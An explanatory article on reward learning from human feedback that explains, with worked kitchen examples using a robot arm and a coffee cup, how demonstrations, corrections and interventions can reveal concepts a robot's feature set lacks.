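# Which kinds of human feedback reveal concepts an agent is missing

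## Missing concepts, wrong weights and the kinds of feedback

In reward learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent infers what people want from what they do and say, so engineers don't have to write out the whole objective by hand. For example, a robot arm might carry a cup of coffee across a kitchen table where a person sits in front of an open laptop. The person wants the cup kept away from both themselves and the laptop, and can teach the arm by guiding it through the task, pushing it aside, stopping it, picking the better of two runs, or saying what is wrong. Researchers disagree about which kind of feedback best exposes a concept that the arm lacks altogether.

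If the arm keeps carrying the cup too close to the laptop, it may be measuring that distance but giving it too little weight. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes how this can happen. A person demonstrating the task concentrates on keeping the cup upright and hitting nothing. Their paths pass the laptop at varying distances, so the arm infers that laptop distance hardly matters.

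The arm may also lack the relevant concept altogether. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) gave an arm three measurements (efficiency of motion, closeness to the table and distance from the laptop), then a demonstration meant only to keep the cup away from a person's body. The arm's software did not compute distance to the body. To someone sitting at the table, this fault looks much like a wrong weight, because in both cases hot coffee comes too close to something that matters.

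### Why weights cannot fill a gap

A little algebra separates the two faults. Most work on the problem scores a whole run of the arm, its trajectory, with the formula

R = w·Φ

R is the reward, a single number for how good the trajectory is. A feature, or concept, is a quantity the agent can compute from a situation and use in judging it. Φ (phi) lists each feature's total over the trajectory. The reward weights w are numbers, one per feature, for how much each counts for or against the outcome. The dot means multiplying each total by its weight and adding the results. The agent's hypothesis space is the set of all reward functions it can consider, which here means every choice of w for a fixed list of features.

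In Bobu and colleagues' kitchen example, the features were the sum of squared speeds (effort), the distance from the table (height), and how far the cup intrudes into a sphere around the laptop. The arm should keep all three low, so their weights are negative. In the made-up numbers below, effort and height each have a weight of −1, and the last column is something the arm cannot compute.

| Route for the cup | Effort | Height | Laptop intrusion | R, laptop weight −0.1 | R, laptop weight −1 | Distance from person |
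|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over the laptop | 2 | 3 | 4 | −5.4 | −9 | 40 cm |
| Between laptop and person | 3 | 3 | 0 | −6 | −6 | 10 cm |
| Behind the laptop | 3 | 3 | 0 | −6 | −6 | 70 cm |

With a laptop weight of −0.1, the arm takes the shortcut over the keyboard. The weight is wrong, and changing that one number to −1 fixes the error by making the shortcut the worst of the three routes.

The arm's three features, however, have the same values for both routes around the laptop, even though the person would much rather have the cup behind the screen than in front of their chest. The difference in reward is w·(0, 0, 0), which is zero for any w. The arm may take the better route by luck, but no weights will make it prefer that route. Distance from the person is a missing concept, meaning something the person cares about that the agent can't express with its existing features, however they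 are weighted.

Real routes rarely match so exactly, which makes the fault harder to spot. If the route behind the laptop happens to be a little lower, a heavier weight on height will send the cup that way, and the person will think the arm has understood. When they move their chair to the other side of the table, the cup will go past their chest again.

In *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018) worked out how much harm such a gap can do. Their learner sees the teacher's features only through a matrix A, which may delete some of them. They define the "teaching risk" as the largest value of w*·v, where w* is the teacher's true weight vector scaled to length one and v is any vector of length at most one that A sends to zero. If A only deletes features, the risk is the length of the part of w* that falls on the deleted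 features. For a user who cares equally about effort, height, laptop and person, each true weight has size 0.5, so an arm with no measure of the person has a teaching risk of 0.5. They proved that, under a smoothness condition on the set of achievable behaviours, whenever the risk is above zero the truly best behaviour is suboptimal under every reward function the learner can express.

Their simplest example is a row of five cells whose rewards rise from −1 on the left to 1 on the right. The learner can only tell whether it is in the middle cell. A perfect teacher heads right and then moves back and forth between the last two cells. If the learner heads left and moves back and forth between the first two, it matches the demonstration exactly on the one feature it can detect.

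Bobu and colleagues stress that any model can fail to capture the motive behind some human action, whether its features are hand-written or learned from data. In a large neural network, it is just harder to say what the hypothesis space contains.

The two faults can be hard to tell apart. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes a robot system that alternates between editing Φ and refitting the weights. The paper distinguishes three defects in a feature set: a relevant feature is absent, an irrelevant one is present, or a feature is at the wrong level of abstraction. If an arm measures distance to the laptop but its owner worries about all electronics, the feature is at the wrong level of abstraction. By the definition above, the arm is also missing a concept when there is a phone on the table.

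Missing concepts and wrong weights need different fixes. Merker and colleagues look for features whose values vary widely across demonstrations. Their robot then tells the person which of these features it is unsure of ("I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop") and collects new demonstrations. This recovered the true weights better than random questions or passively gathered data did. But the method starts from a list of candidate features, so the robot cannot ask about a feature that is not on the list.

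### Five kinds of feedback

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveys 141 papers and sorts the feedback in them along nine dimensions. Five broader kinds are enough for the dispute about missing concepts, and each has a counterpart in language model training.

A demonstration is a full example of the task done the way the person wants. With a robot arm, the person holds the arm and moves the cup from the shelf to the table while its motors only cancel gravity. With a language model, a person writes a complete answer for the model to imitate.

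A correction is a change the person makes to the agent's behaviour or output, such as a push on a robot's moving arm or an edit to a text that a model has drafted. Edits can also be used as other kinds of feedback. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* that one edited email can serve as a demonstration (the model trains on the edited version), a preference (the edited version beats the draft) or a cost (the amount of editing measures how bad the draft was).

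An intervention is a person stopping the agent or taking over, including when they do it. Users of software agents do this routinely. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to logging. The developers interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, and in a further 45.7% they pushed back with a correction, a rejection or a report of failure.

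People stop agents for different reasons, and a stop alone does not show which reason applies. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded 20 people on 400 web tasks. Some stepped in because the agent had made a mistake or was repeating the same steps, others because it could not handle a captcha or a drop-down menu. Others had a preference, such as a brand of toothpaste, that they mentioned only when they saw the agent going against it.

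In a pairwise comparison, someone judges which of two behaviours or outputs is better, without giving a reason. For example, the person might watch two runs of the arm and pick one, or an annotator might read two chatbot answers and label the better one. Such preference labels are so common in language-model training that, as Metz and colleagues note, people often use "reinforcement learning from human feedback" to mean only learning from these comparisons.

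A critique is a comment in ordinary language on what is wrong, such as "you're too close to me". In CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, annotators mark the parts of an answer that they liked or disliked and write down why. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) describes a written comment as more informative than a single score and says it takes less effort to give than a full demonstration. A comment can locate an error or name the constraint the model broke.

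### Feedback as a choice

One formula can cover all five kinds of feedback. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats every piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options, though the person often doesn't think of it as a choice. To interpret the feedback, the agent needs to know the options and how each one maps to robot behaviour. The paper discusses language in the form of instructions such as "avoid the rug", and critiques can be treated the same way.

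| Feedback | Options | Behaviour each option maps to |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have shown | That trajectory |
| Correction | Every push the person could have given | The planned trajectory, bent smoothly to fit the push |
| Intervention | Switch off, or do nothing | The path so far and then standing still, or the planned path |
| Pairwise comparison | The two trajectories on offer | The trajectory picked |
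| Critique | Every remark the person could have made | All trajectories that fit the remark, each equally likely |

In the noisily rational model of choice, the person tends to choose the option whose behaviour has the higher reward. The probability of choosing an option is exp(β × reward) divided by the sum of that quantity over all the options. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and when β is large they almost always pick the best option. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula as the model that assumes least about a person who settles for "good enough". Many methods fix β in advance; others estimate it and take a low value as a sign that a concept may be missing.

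In the kitchen example, suppose the arm considers laptop weights of −0.1 and −1 equally likely, and β is 1. The person compares the route over the laptop with the route behind it and picks the one behind. Under a weight of −0.1, the route over the laptop has a reward of −5.4 and the route behind it has a reward of −6, so the model gives this pick a probability of exp(−6) / (exp(−6) + exp(−5.4)), about 0.35. Under a weight of −1, the rewards are −9 and −6, and the probability is about 0.95. By Bayes' rule, the arm's belief in the weight of −1 rises from 0.5 to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.35), or 0.73. A second identical answer raises it to 0.88.

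Next the person sees the two routes that go around the laptop, and again picks the one behind it. Both routes score −6 under both weights, so the pick has a probability of 0.5 either way and the arm's belief does not change. A different β would not help, because β multiplies a difference of zero. If the person makes the same pick twenty times in a row, anybody reading the answers would suspect that the person had a reason. The model instead treats the answers as twenty coin flips that all came up heads, a one-in-a-million event, and the belief about w still does not change.

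The same thing happens with other kinds of feedback. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, apply the framework to demonstrations, comparisons, emergency stops and corrections. As β goes to infinity, each piece of feedback becomes a condition w·(Φ⁺ − Φ⁻) ≥ 0, where Φ⁺ belongs to the behaviour the person favoured and Φ⁻ to the alternative. When the features are equal the condition reads 0 ≥ 0, which every w satisfies. (How far each kind of feedback narrows w when the features are right is a separate question, with proofs of its own.)

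A critique reveals no more about missing concepts if the agent handles it this way. To work out which trajectories fit "you're too close to me", the arm already needs some measure of distance from the speaker. Once the agent has converted the remark into a set of trajectories scored by w·Φ, it no longer represents the word "me". This limitation comes from the fixed Φ, since the framework allows the reward to be any function of the trajectory.

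A case study by Jeon and colleagues illustrates how little feedback an arm needs when it does have the concept. Their arm has to balance efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a human, and it can compute all three. It starts with 1,371 candidate weight settings. After a designer's first attempt at a reward function, one improved trajectory and one comparison, every remaining setting gives the best path in all four of the study's environments.

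### Detecting, identifying and acquiring

An arm that cannot compute the distance to a person takes more steps to correct. Somebody or something has to detect that a concept is missing, identify it, and enable the arm to compute it in new situations as well as those where the person taught it.

Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, built a system that does these jobs in sequence. In their version of the kitchen, the arm has no measure of laptop distance, and the person pushes the cup away from the laptop. If no choice of weights explains the push well, the estimate of β falls below a threshold and the arm delays updating w. It asks the person to guide it along several paths, each from a place where the missing quantity is high to one where it is low, and trains a small neural network on them. The arm adds the network's output to Φ with a weight of zero,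 then uses the original push to set that weight.

Here the person, not the arm, identifies laptop distance as the missing concept. The method assumes that whoever gave the push knows what it was about.

A method for detecting missing features can also be triggered by a feature that the robot learned badly and that fails in a new setting. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adds a step that distinguishes the two cases. The robot asks the person for new data only when the feature is missing, and otherwise uses artificial variations on the data it already has.

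People disagree about feedback partly because they want it for different purposes. Advocates of demonstrations want to detect a missing concept, which they can do when the person does something that no reward function in the hypothesis space explains. Advocates of corrections and interventions add that the time and place of a push narrow down what it was about. Comparisons are also meant for detection, but there must be enough of them for the gap to show up somewhere. Words are best at identifying the concept, since a critique can name it, but a robot arm that is told "you're too close to me" still has to be able to measure the distance. Those who would ask people about the concept itself mostly want to give the arm that measurement.

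## The view that demonstrations reveal a gap by failing to fit

A person giving a demonstration chooses from every trajectory they could have shown, so an arm that lacks the right concept may have no good explanation for the choice. Suppose someone guides the cup on a long detour over a corner of the laptop to keep hot coffee away from their chest. If the arm measures only effort, height and closeness to the laptop, no weighting of those features makes this path a good one. Bobu and colleagues argue that the arm should then lower its confidence in its features, because if no hypothesis makes the demonstration likely, the hypothesis space is too limited.

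Many earlier methods could not reach that conclusion. Some kept a full probability distribution over the weights, but those probabilities have to add up to one, so the arm could represent uncertainty about which hypothesis was right but not the possibility that all of them were wrong. Bobu and colleagues also do not think it is safe to enlarge the hypothesis space after every surprise, because the model may then overfit to the latest demonstration.

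### How the arm measures a poor fit

In the noisily rational model, β sets how strongly the person favours trajectories with a high reward. Bobu and colleagues have the arm estimate β together with the weights, and they call this estimate situational confidence. The arm keeps a joint belief b(w, β), which is a probability for each combination of weights and confidence. After a demonstration ξ, Bayes' rule gives the new belief b′:

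b′(w, β) ∝ b(w, β) × exp(β w·Φ(ξ)) / Σ exp(β w·Φ(ξ′))

The sum runs over the trajectories ξ′ that the person could have shown. The sign ∝ means the arm rescales the results so they add up to one.

The formula contains w and β only as a product, so doubling every weight and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The same behavior could therefore come from a careful person with mild preferences or a careless person with strong ones. Bobu and colleagues remove this ambiguity by giving every weight vector a length of one, which lets the arm compare β across hypotheses.

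No computer can list every possible trajectory, so Bobu and colleagues drew random weight vectors, had a standard optimiser find the best path for each, and used the resulting 1,500 trajectories to represent the full set. They concede that this shortcut has no theoretical justification, though it worked well in practice. They also limited w to 19 vectors and β to nine values between 0.01 and 100, so the belief is a table of 171 probabilities, which start out equal.

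A made-up example shows how a poor fit lowers β. The person can choose from four routes, and the arm evaluates the hypothesis that only the laptop matters, w = (0, 0, −1).

| Route for the cup | Effort | Height | Laptop intrusion | Probability at β = 0.01 | Probability at β = 1 | Probability at β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over the laptop | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0.24 | 0.01 | almost 0 |
| Between laptop and person | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
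| Behind the laptop | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Long detour | 5 | 4 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.06 | almost 0 |

A higher β makes the route behind the laptop more likely and the detour less likely. If the person demonstrates the detour, the lowest β therefore fits best, and the arm treats the person as acting at random. This holds for any weights that favor keeping the three features low, because the detour is worse than the average route on all three.

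The arm finds the most probable β for each weight vector. If all of these β values are below a threshold ε, it flags that a concept may be missing. Bobu and colleagues suggest using a few simulated trajectories to choose ε.

The arm's next step depends on its job. An arm carrying something with a person might stop and ask, while another might ignore the input and continue. An arm that plans with its average belief ignores the input automatically, because at β = 0 every trajectory is equally likely under all weights, so the demonstration provides no information about w.

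A flawless demonstration can get a low confidence score if the arm lacks the feature being demonstrated. Bobu and colleagues used a computer to generate a perfect demonstration of keeping the cup away from a person's body. The arm had no feature for that distance, so it spread its belief almost evenly over the weights and settled on the lowest values of β, the confidence score. A person's imperfect attempt to keep the cup near the table scored higher because the arm could measure the cup's distance from the table.

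### Demonstrations from twelve people

Bobu and colleagues then tried the method on demonstrations from 12 people, using a robot arm with seven joints. After some practice, each person guided a cup of coffee from the upper shelf of a cupboard, across a laptop, to just above a table. The instructions changed between cases, but the arm's three features stayed the same.

When people tried to keep the cup away from the laptop, ten of the 12 demonstrations gave high confidence in the correct weights. The other two passed too close to the laptop. When the arm learned from all 12 together, these two lowered the most probable β to about 1, compared with 100 for a single good demonstration. The arm still found the right weights, with more certainty than before, but a threshold chosen to suit one good demonstration could have raised a false alarm.

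Next, people tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies. No weight vector stood out, and low values of β were the most probable for every vector. With all 12 demonstrations, even more of the belief moved to the lowest β. The view predicts this pattern for a missing concept.

The pattern did not hold when people started from a different position. They still tried to protect their bodies, but some of their paths also happened to stay well away from the laptop. The arm inferred from one of these paths, with high confidence, that the person was avoiding the laptop. Other people ignored the laptop and took the shortest path that avoided their body, and one such demonstration gave low confidence. When the arm used all 12 demonstrations, its confidence stayed low, with a slight lean towards the laptop explanation.

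A known feature that correlates with the missing one can therefore hide the gap. In the made-up example, a person who picks the route behind the laptop to protect their chest gives the same demonstration as someone worried about the laptop.

The last case showed the opposite error. People tried to keep the cup close to the table, and the arm already had a feature for this, the sum of the cup's distances from the table at every point on the path. The best path by that measure drops straight to the table and then slides along just above it. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which felt more natural. A single demonstration of this kind appeared noisy under the arm's model, and several weight vectors explained it about equally well. With all 12 demonstrations, the arm found the right weights with reasonably high confidence.

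Bobu and colleagues regard masking as perhaps the biggest limitation of their approach, and they expect it to get worse as hypothesis spaces grow. The more reward functions an arm can consider, the more likely one of them is to explain a given demonstration by accident. Engineers usually add features to make gaps rarer, but doing so also makes the remaining gaps harder to notice.

They propose more varied input as the remedy. Each demonstration might fit some hypothesis, but eventually no single hypothesis will fit them all. In the kitchen, that would mean moving the chair and the laptop between demonstrations, so that avoiding one no longer means avoiding the other.

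Later work also tried to fill the gap after detecting it. In *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021) built a robot that infers what its user is trying to do and helps them do it. When none of its stored intents explains the user's input, the robot hands back control. It can then observe the task without interfering, learn the new intent and add it to its repertoire. In their tests, the robot outperformed earlier assistance methods on unfamiliar tasks and still performed well on familiar ones.

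### Clumsy demonstrators and different pictures of the task

A poor fit can have other causes. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a poor hypothesis space from a wrong model of how the person behaves.

The person may simply be clumsy, since an arm with seven joints is awkward to steer. Repeated demonstrations help to rule this out. Random slips go in different directions, so one set of weights should stand out after many demonstrations. This happened when people avoided the laptop and when they kept the cup near the table. When they avoided their own bodies in the first of the two set-ups, no set of weights stood out even after 12 demonstrations. A low β therefore suggests clumsiness if one set of weights clearly stands out, and a gap if none does. This is only a rough guide, because a correlated feature can also make one set stand out.

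Repetition is less useful if the person's model of the task differs from the arm's, because they may make the same odd choice every time. *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (2021) introduces the term "construal" for the simplified version of a task that someone plans with, which contains only some of the task's causes and effects. A good construal leaves out details that don't matter, but people can also leave out something that does. For example, a person who doesn't realise that the arm can reach behind the laptop's screen will guide the cup past their own chest. If the arm assumes they knew about the other route, it may infer that they prefer the one past their chest.

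Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, designed a learner that infers the reward and the construal together. The standard approach asks which reward R best explains the person's path ζ, and assumes that the person knows T, the way actions really change the world. Rane and colleagues replace T with the person's own version of it, T̃, and infer both unknowns:

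P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃)

The first term on the right is the probability that someone who wants R and believes the world works like T̃ would take this path. The second is how plausible that combination was beforehand. A person might walk past a shop because they dislike it or because they think it is closed, and this formula lets the learner consider both explanations.

Rane and colleagues also show that a learner who ignores construals loses at most γ|R|max / (1 − γ)² times the largest difference between T and T̃. Here |R|max is the size of the largest reward, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. The factor γ / (1 − γ)² is 90 when γ is 0.9 and 9,900 when γ is 0.99, so a small misunderstanding can matter a great deal in a long task. This limit describes the worst case, and the typical loss may be much smaller.

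They illustrate the problem with Alice, who wants a coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through an unlocked building. Alice doesn't know that the building is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes that she knows it's unlocked will wrongly conclude that she prefers the restaurant.

The experiment used three small mazes with a pink goal and a yellow goal. Some blocks had light blue notches that people could walk through. Rane and colleagues simulated four walkers, who differed in which goal they preferred and whether they understood the notches. The walker whose preference was hardest to infer preferred pink but did not understand the notches, so it reached pink in only one of the three mazes. The standard learner confidently inferred that this walker preferred yellow, while the joint learner correctly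 inferred pink.

Rane and colleagues then showed the same paths to 100 people. For the hardest walker, 70% of them identified the preferred goal, compared with 98% or 99% for the other three. Their answers correlated at 0.970 with the joint learner's and 0.757 with the standard learner's, though these figures rest on only four walkers. The instructions had told people that a walker might overlook the notches and think a goal was out of reach. The study shows that people can use this explanation when they know about it, but they might not have thought of it themselves.

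A demonstrator's different picture of the task can also look like noise. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) simulated a driver who tends to overlook ice on the road, then fitted a standard model to 100 of the driver's trips. The model had the true reward and could adjust β, the rate of random choices, the value of future rewards and a bonus for driving on ice between traffic cones. Even the best-fitting model drove more erratically than the original driver and sometimes failed to reach the goal. The driver visited two patches of ice about equally often, while the fitted model mostly visited one.

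This is a counterexample to the simplest version of the view. The model's reward function included everything the driver cared about, but the model still fitted badly because it didn't account for the driver not having noticed the ice. An arm that responded to such a misfit by adding a new feature to its reward would be fixing the wrong part of the model.

Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers and could often work out what a driver was overlooking. They recovered the drivers' tendencies to notice or ignore ice and cones fairly well, but did less well with parked cars. Hitting a parked car carries such a heavy penalty that drivers attend to them whatever their tendencies, so their behaviour reveals little about those tendencies.

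This method assumes the reward is known, and all the drivers were simulated. Rane and colleagues also infer the reward, but they specify in advance which misunderstanding the learner should look for. In a real kitchen, a robot arm would often have to infer both what the person cares about and what they have overlooked.

### Features that people neglect while demonstrating

People also demonstrate some parts of a task more carefully than others. A single β cannot represent this, because it treats the person as equally careful about everything. The question-asking method of Merker and colleagues, called Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying, therefore gives each feature i its own rationality value βᵢ:

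P(ξ | w, β) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ wᵢ Φᵢ(ξ))

If βᵢ is zero for laptop distance, that term disappears and every laptop weight explains the demonstrations equally well. The term also disappears if the laptop weight is zero, so the arm cannot determine from the demonstrations alone whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or wasn't paying attention to it.

The arm can still work out which features to ask about, because neglected ones vary more from one demonstration to the next. To find out how much variation is normal, Merker and colleagues simulated demonstrators who pursued every possible subset of the features and ignored the rest. The arm compares the variance in the real demonstrations with these references and picks the set of neglected features that best explains it. (A language model first removes features that are irrelevant to the task.)

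After the arm names those features and collects new demonstrations, it refits the weights. It gives the named features a high βᵢ in the new demonstrations and a low βᵢ in the old ones, and does the reverse for the other features.

Merker and colleagues first tested this in simulation, with a robot arm that had to keep a coffee cup upright, near the table, and away from a laptop and a person. The simulated teacher gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of these four features, then up to five new demonstrations. When the teacher neglected one feature, the method beat random questions in all four cases. It also beat them when the teacher neglected two, though the size of the gain depended on the pair. There was less room for improvement when the neglected feature was closeness to the table, because paths that did well on the other three features often kept the cup low anyway.

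In a study with a real robot arm, 12 people gave 216 demonstrations. The arm either just asked for a demonstration, first showed how it would do the task, or named the feature it was uncertain about. Merker and colleagues measured how much the new demonstrations changed the quality of the arm's choice of trajectories, on a scale where 1 is the difference between the worst and best available trajectories. The score rose by 0.021 when the arm named the feature. It fell by 0.018 when the arm gave no guidance and by 0.016 when it showed its own attempt.

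Most of this benefit came from how the arm weighted the demonstrations. Without the separate βᵢ values, the score fell by 0.017 even when the arm had named the feature. When Merker and colleagues applied the weighting to all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer statistically significant. They argue that the weighting is justified only when the arm has named a feature, because otherwise there are no grounds for assuming what the person was attending to. If they are right, the question is useful mainly because it lets the arm interpret the demonstrations given in response.

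The wording of the question also caused trouble. Merker and colleagues report in an appendix that people understood "uncertain about distance to the laptop" in two ways. Some showed the arm how to work at a safe distance from the laptop, and ended up closer to it than before. Others moved as far away from it as they could. With guidance, the spread between people on the named feature grew from 0.062 to 0.137 for distance to the laptop, and from 0.022 to 0.099 for distance to a person. Rerunning the arm's variance test on these demonstrations, pooled together, might indicate that people were still neglecting the feature the arm had just asked about.

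*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a follow-up, uses the same diagnosis to choose pairwise comparisons. The method keeps what the arm learned about well-taught features, discards what it learned about neglected ones, and then has the arm pick the comparisons it would learn most from. In simulation, the arm's choices after five comparisons were on average 13.0% better than with the standard method, and 30.8% better in the most favourable case.

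The follow-up also measured the effect of a mistaken diagnosis. If the arm wrongly classifies a feature as neglected, it discards good information and performs worse until the answers replace it. The user studies in both papers avoided this risk because the researchers told the arm which feature was neglected. Those studies therefore tested how well people respond to a correct diagnosis, and only the simulations tested the diagnosis itself.

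Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying starts from a given list of features, so it finds known features that got too little attention rather than missing concepts. If the kitchen arm has no measure of distance to a person, it may ask about the wrong thing. People who steer the cup around their own bodies only to avoid getting burned may pass the laptop at many different distances. The arm would then report that it is uncertain about the laptop and ask them for more demonstrations.

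## The view that corrections and interventions point to the gap

A demonstration covers a whole task, although the person may have cared about only a few moments of it. Corrections and interventions are more selective because they start from the agent's mistake. Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup along its planned path, and the person pushes the cup away when it comes near their chest. The arm's behaviour was presumably tolerable until then, so the push shows when and where it stopped being tolerable, and which way the person wanted the cup to go.

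People also don't have to think of everything in advance. In Guo and colleagues' study, some web users mentioned a preference only when the agent went against it. Similarly, someone demonstrating the cup task may forget to show something but object at once if the arm gets it wrong.

### How an arm learns from a push

Most robot arms that work near people treat a push as a disturbance. They give way while the person is pushing and then return to their planned path. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, argue that people often push an arm on purpose, because it is doing the task wrongly. Their arm bends its planned trajectory ξᵣ smoothly in the direction of the push and assumes that the result, ξₕ, is what the person wanted. It then updates its weights:

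new w = old w + α × (Φ(ξₕ) − Φ(ξᵣ))

The number α sets the step size. A feature's weight goes up if the push raised that feature's total and down if the push lowered it. The arm replans the rest of the movement with the new weights during the task.

Ten people compared this arm with one that gave way when pushed but did not learn from it. Their tasks were to make each arm keep a cup upright, carry it lower, or keep it away from a laptop. With the learning arm, they pushed with less force and for less time, and the cup stayed closer to the path they had been told to aim for. They rated the learning arm's understanding of what they wanted at 5.1 out of 7, and the other arm's at 1.7. In each task, though, the learning arm already had the feature it needed.

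A real push often changes more than the person intends. Someone who presses the cup down towards the table may also tilt it, and the arm would then learn to tilt cups. Losey and colleagues, who first published this idea in 2018, therefore tried updating one feature at a time. The arm updates only the weight of the feature that the push changed most, measured on a scale that makes the features comparable.

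This rule assumes that people mean to fix one thing at a time. The researchers did not measure whether people do so, and they told participants which rule the arm was using, so participants could have adapted to it. Still, the rule helped when pushes were noisy. A simulated person who tended to accidentally pull the cup towards themselves had to correct the arm at 5.24 time steps on average when the arm updated every weight, and at 3.56 when it updated only one.

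The results with 12 real people were mixed. When the weights for height and cup angle were both wrong, the one-at-a-time arm learned better weights. When only the height weight was wrong, it disturbed the correct cup angle weight less but learned the height weight less accurately. In both tasks it made fewer updates in the wrong direction, but people used about as much time and force correcting it as they did with the other arm.

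The rule chooses among the features the arm already has, so it cannot pick the right one if the concept is missing. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) gives an example that fits the kitchen. A person pushes the arm away from their body, but the arm doesn't compute its distance from the person. The push also changes the cup's height, so the arm learns to carry the cup closer to the table. Updating one weight at a time would only limit the arm to one false conclusion instead of several.

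### Did the person push harder than they needed to?

In that example, a person who only wanted the cup lower could have pressed straight down. Pushing sideways took extra effort, which suggests that they wanted something else. Bobu and colleagues used this idea to derive an estimate of β that the arm can calculate almost in real time.

They assume that the person first decides what feature values they want and then looks for an easy push that achieves them. Let u be the push, written as a list of forces, and ‖u‖² its squared size. Let u* be the smallest push that would have given the same values for all the features the arm knows. Both pushes lead to the same w·Φ, so the weights drop out of the comparison and only the effort is left. After an approximation, the probability of the person's push is proportional to

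β^(k/2) × exp(−βλ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ is the cost of effort. To find the β that makes this probability largest, take the logarithm and set its derivative to zero. This gives k/(2β) = λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²), and therefore

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

The hat on β̂ means that it is an estimate, made from the information the arm has. It is high when the push seems close to the easiest one available and low when the person seems to have wasted a lot of effort.

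In a made-up example with two directions (k = 2) and λ = 1, the arm represents only the cup's height, which depends only on the downward part of the push.

| Push | Downward force | Sideways force | ‖u‖² | ‖u*‖² | β̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly down | 3 | 0.5 | 9.25 | 9 | 4 |
| Mostly sideways | 1 | 3 | 10 | 1 | 0.11 |

The two pushes are about equally strong. In the first, nearly all the force went into lowering the cup, so the arm can interpret the push as a correction to the cup's height. In the second, a downward force of 1 would have lowered the cup just as far, and the arm cannot account for the rest of the force.

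Now suppose the arm can also measure the distance to the person, and that only sideways force changes it. Bobu and colleagues calculate β̂ separately for each feature, because people tend to change more than one by accident. For the second push, the easiest way to get the same distance is a sideways force of 3, so ‖u*‖² is 9 and β̂ for distance is 1. β̂ for height is still 0.11, so the arm would now learn mainly about distance. Whether β̂ is low thus depends as much on the arm's list of features as on the push.

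The arm still needs a way to tell when β̂ is too low for its features to explain a push. Bobu and colleagues collected pushes whose purpose they knew and recorded the typical values of β̂ for pushes about features the arm had and for pushes about features it lacked. For each new push, the arm uses these two distributions to estimate the probability that its features can explain the push. It then multiplies the usual weight update by a fraction that depends on this estimate, so a push its features can explain has its full effect, while one they almost certainly cannot explain leaves the weights unchanged.

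This test can miss a gap for the same reason that a demonstration can. If someone protects their face by pressing the cup straight down, the push is also an excellent way to lower the cup, so the arm will infer that they care about the cup's height.

### What the arm did with pushes it could not explain

To test the estimate, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to push a robot arm as it carried a cup along a fixed path. Each push was meant to change the cup's height, its angle or its distance from the person. The arm did not learn from the pushes during this stage. Afterwards, the researchers calculated what β̂ would have been if the arm had known different subsets of these features, so the same push could be explained in one calculation and unexplained in another.

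β̂ was significantly higher when the arm knew the feature that the person was trying to change (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017). For pushes about unknown features it was usually close to zero. For the others it had a higher average but varied widely, because some people pushed more skilfully than others. By the standard conversion, this F value means that knowing the right feature accounted for only about 2% of the variation in β̂ that the analysis had left to explain. The averages clearly differ, but a single low value could easily come from a clumsy push.

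The recordings also showed that pushes meant to correct unknown features still changed the known ones noticeably, so an arm that updated on every push would have learned something false.

In a two-by-two study, 12 people then taught an arm that learned as it moved. The arm either learned equally from every push or used β̂ to decide how much to learn from each, and it either had or lacked the feature that people needed to correct. The arm carried the cup too high in two of the four tasks and held it at the wrong angle in the other two. Before each task, people saw the arm's faulty path and the path they should teach it.

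The researchers measured regret as the difference in feature values between the path people were supposed to teach and the one the arm followed. When the arm lacked the needed feature, using β̂ significantly reduced regret (p = 0.001). When it had the feature, the two methods did equally well (p = 0.9991). The weights also varied less with β̂ when the feature was missing. An arm that had only a height feature and treated every push as reliable moved up and down erratically as the person tried to straighten the cup, while the arm that used β̂ moved smoothly.

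However, a smooth path does not guarantee an upright cup. The arm learned to ignore the push without learning the concept behind it. The survey answers are consistent with this. People noticed that the arm with β̂ picked up fewer unwanted lessons (p = 0.0046), but they did not think it completed the task better (p = 0.348) or better understood what they wanted (p = 0.46). If the person wants the cup upright and the arm has no measure of the cup's angle, the person will have to straighten it again next time.

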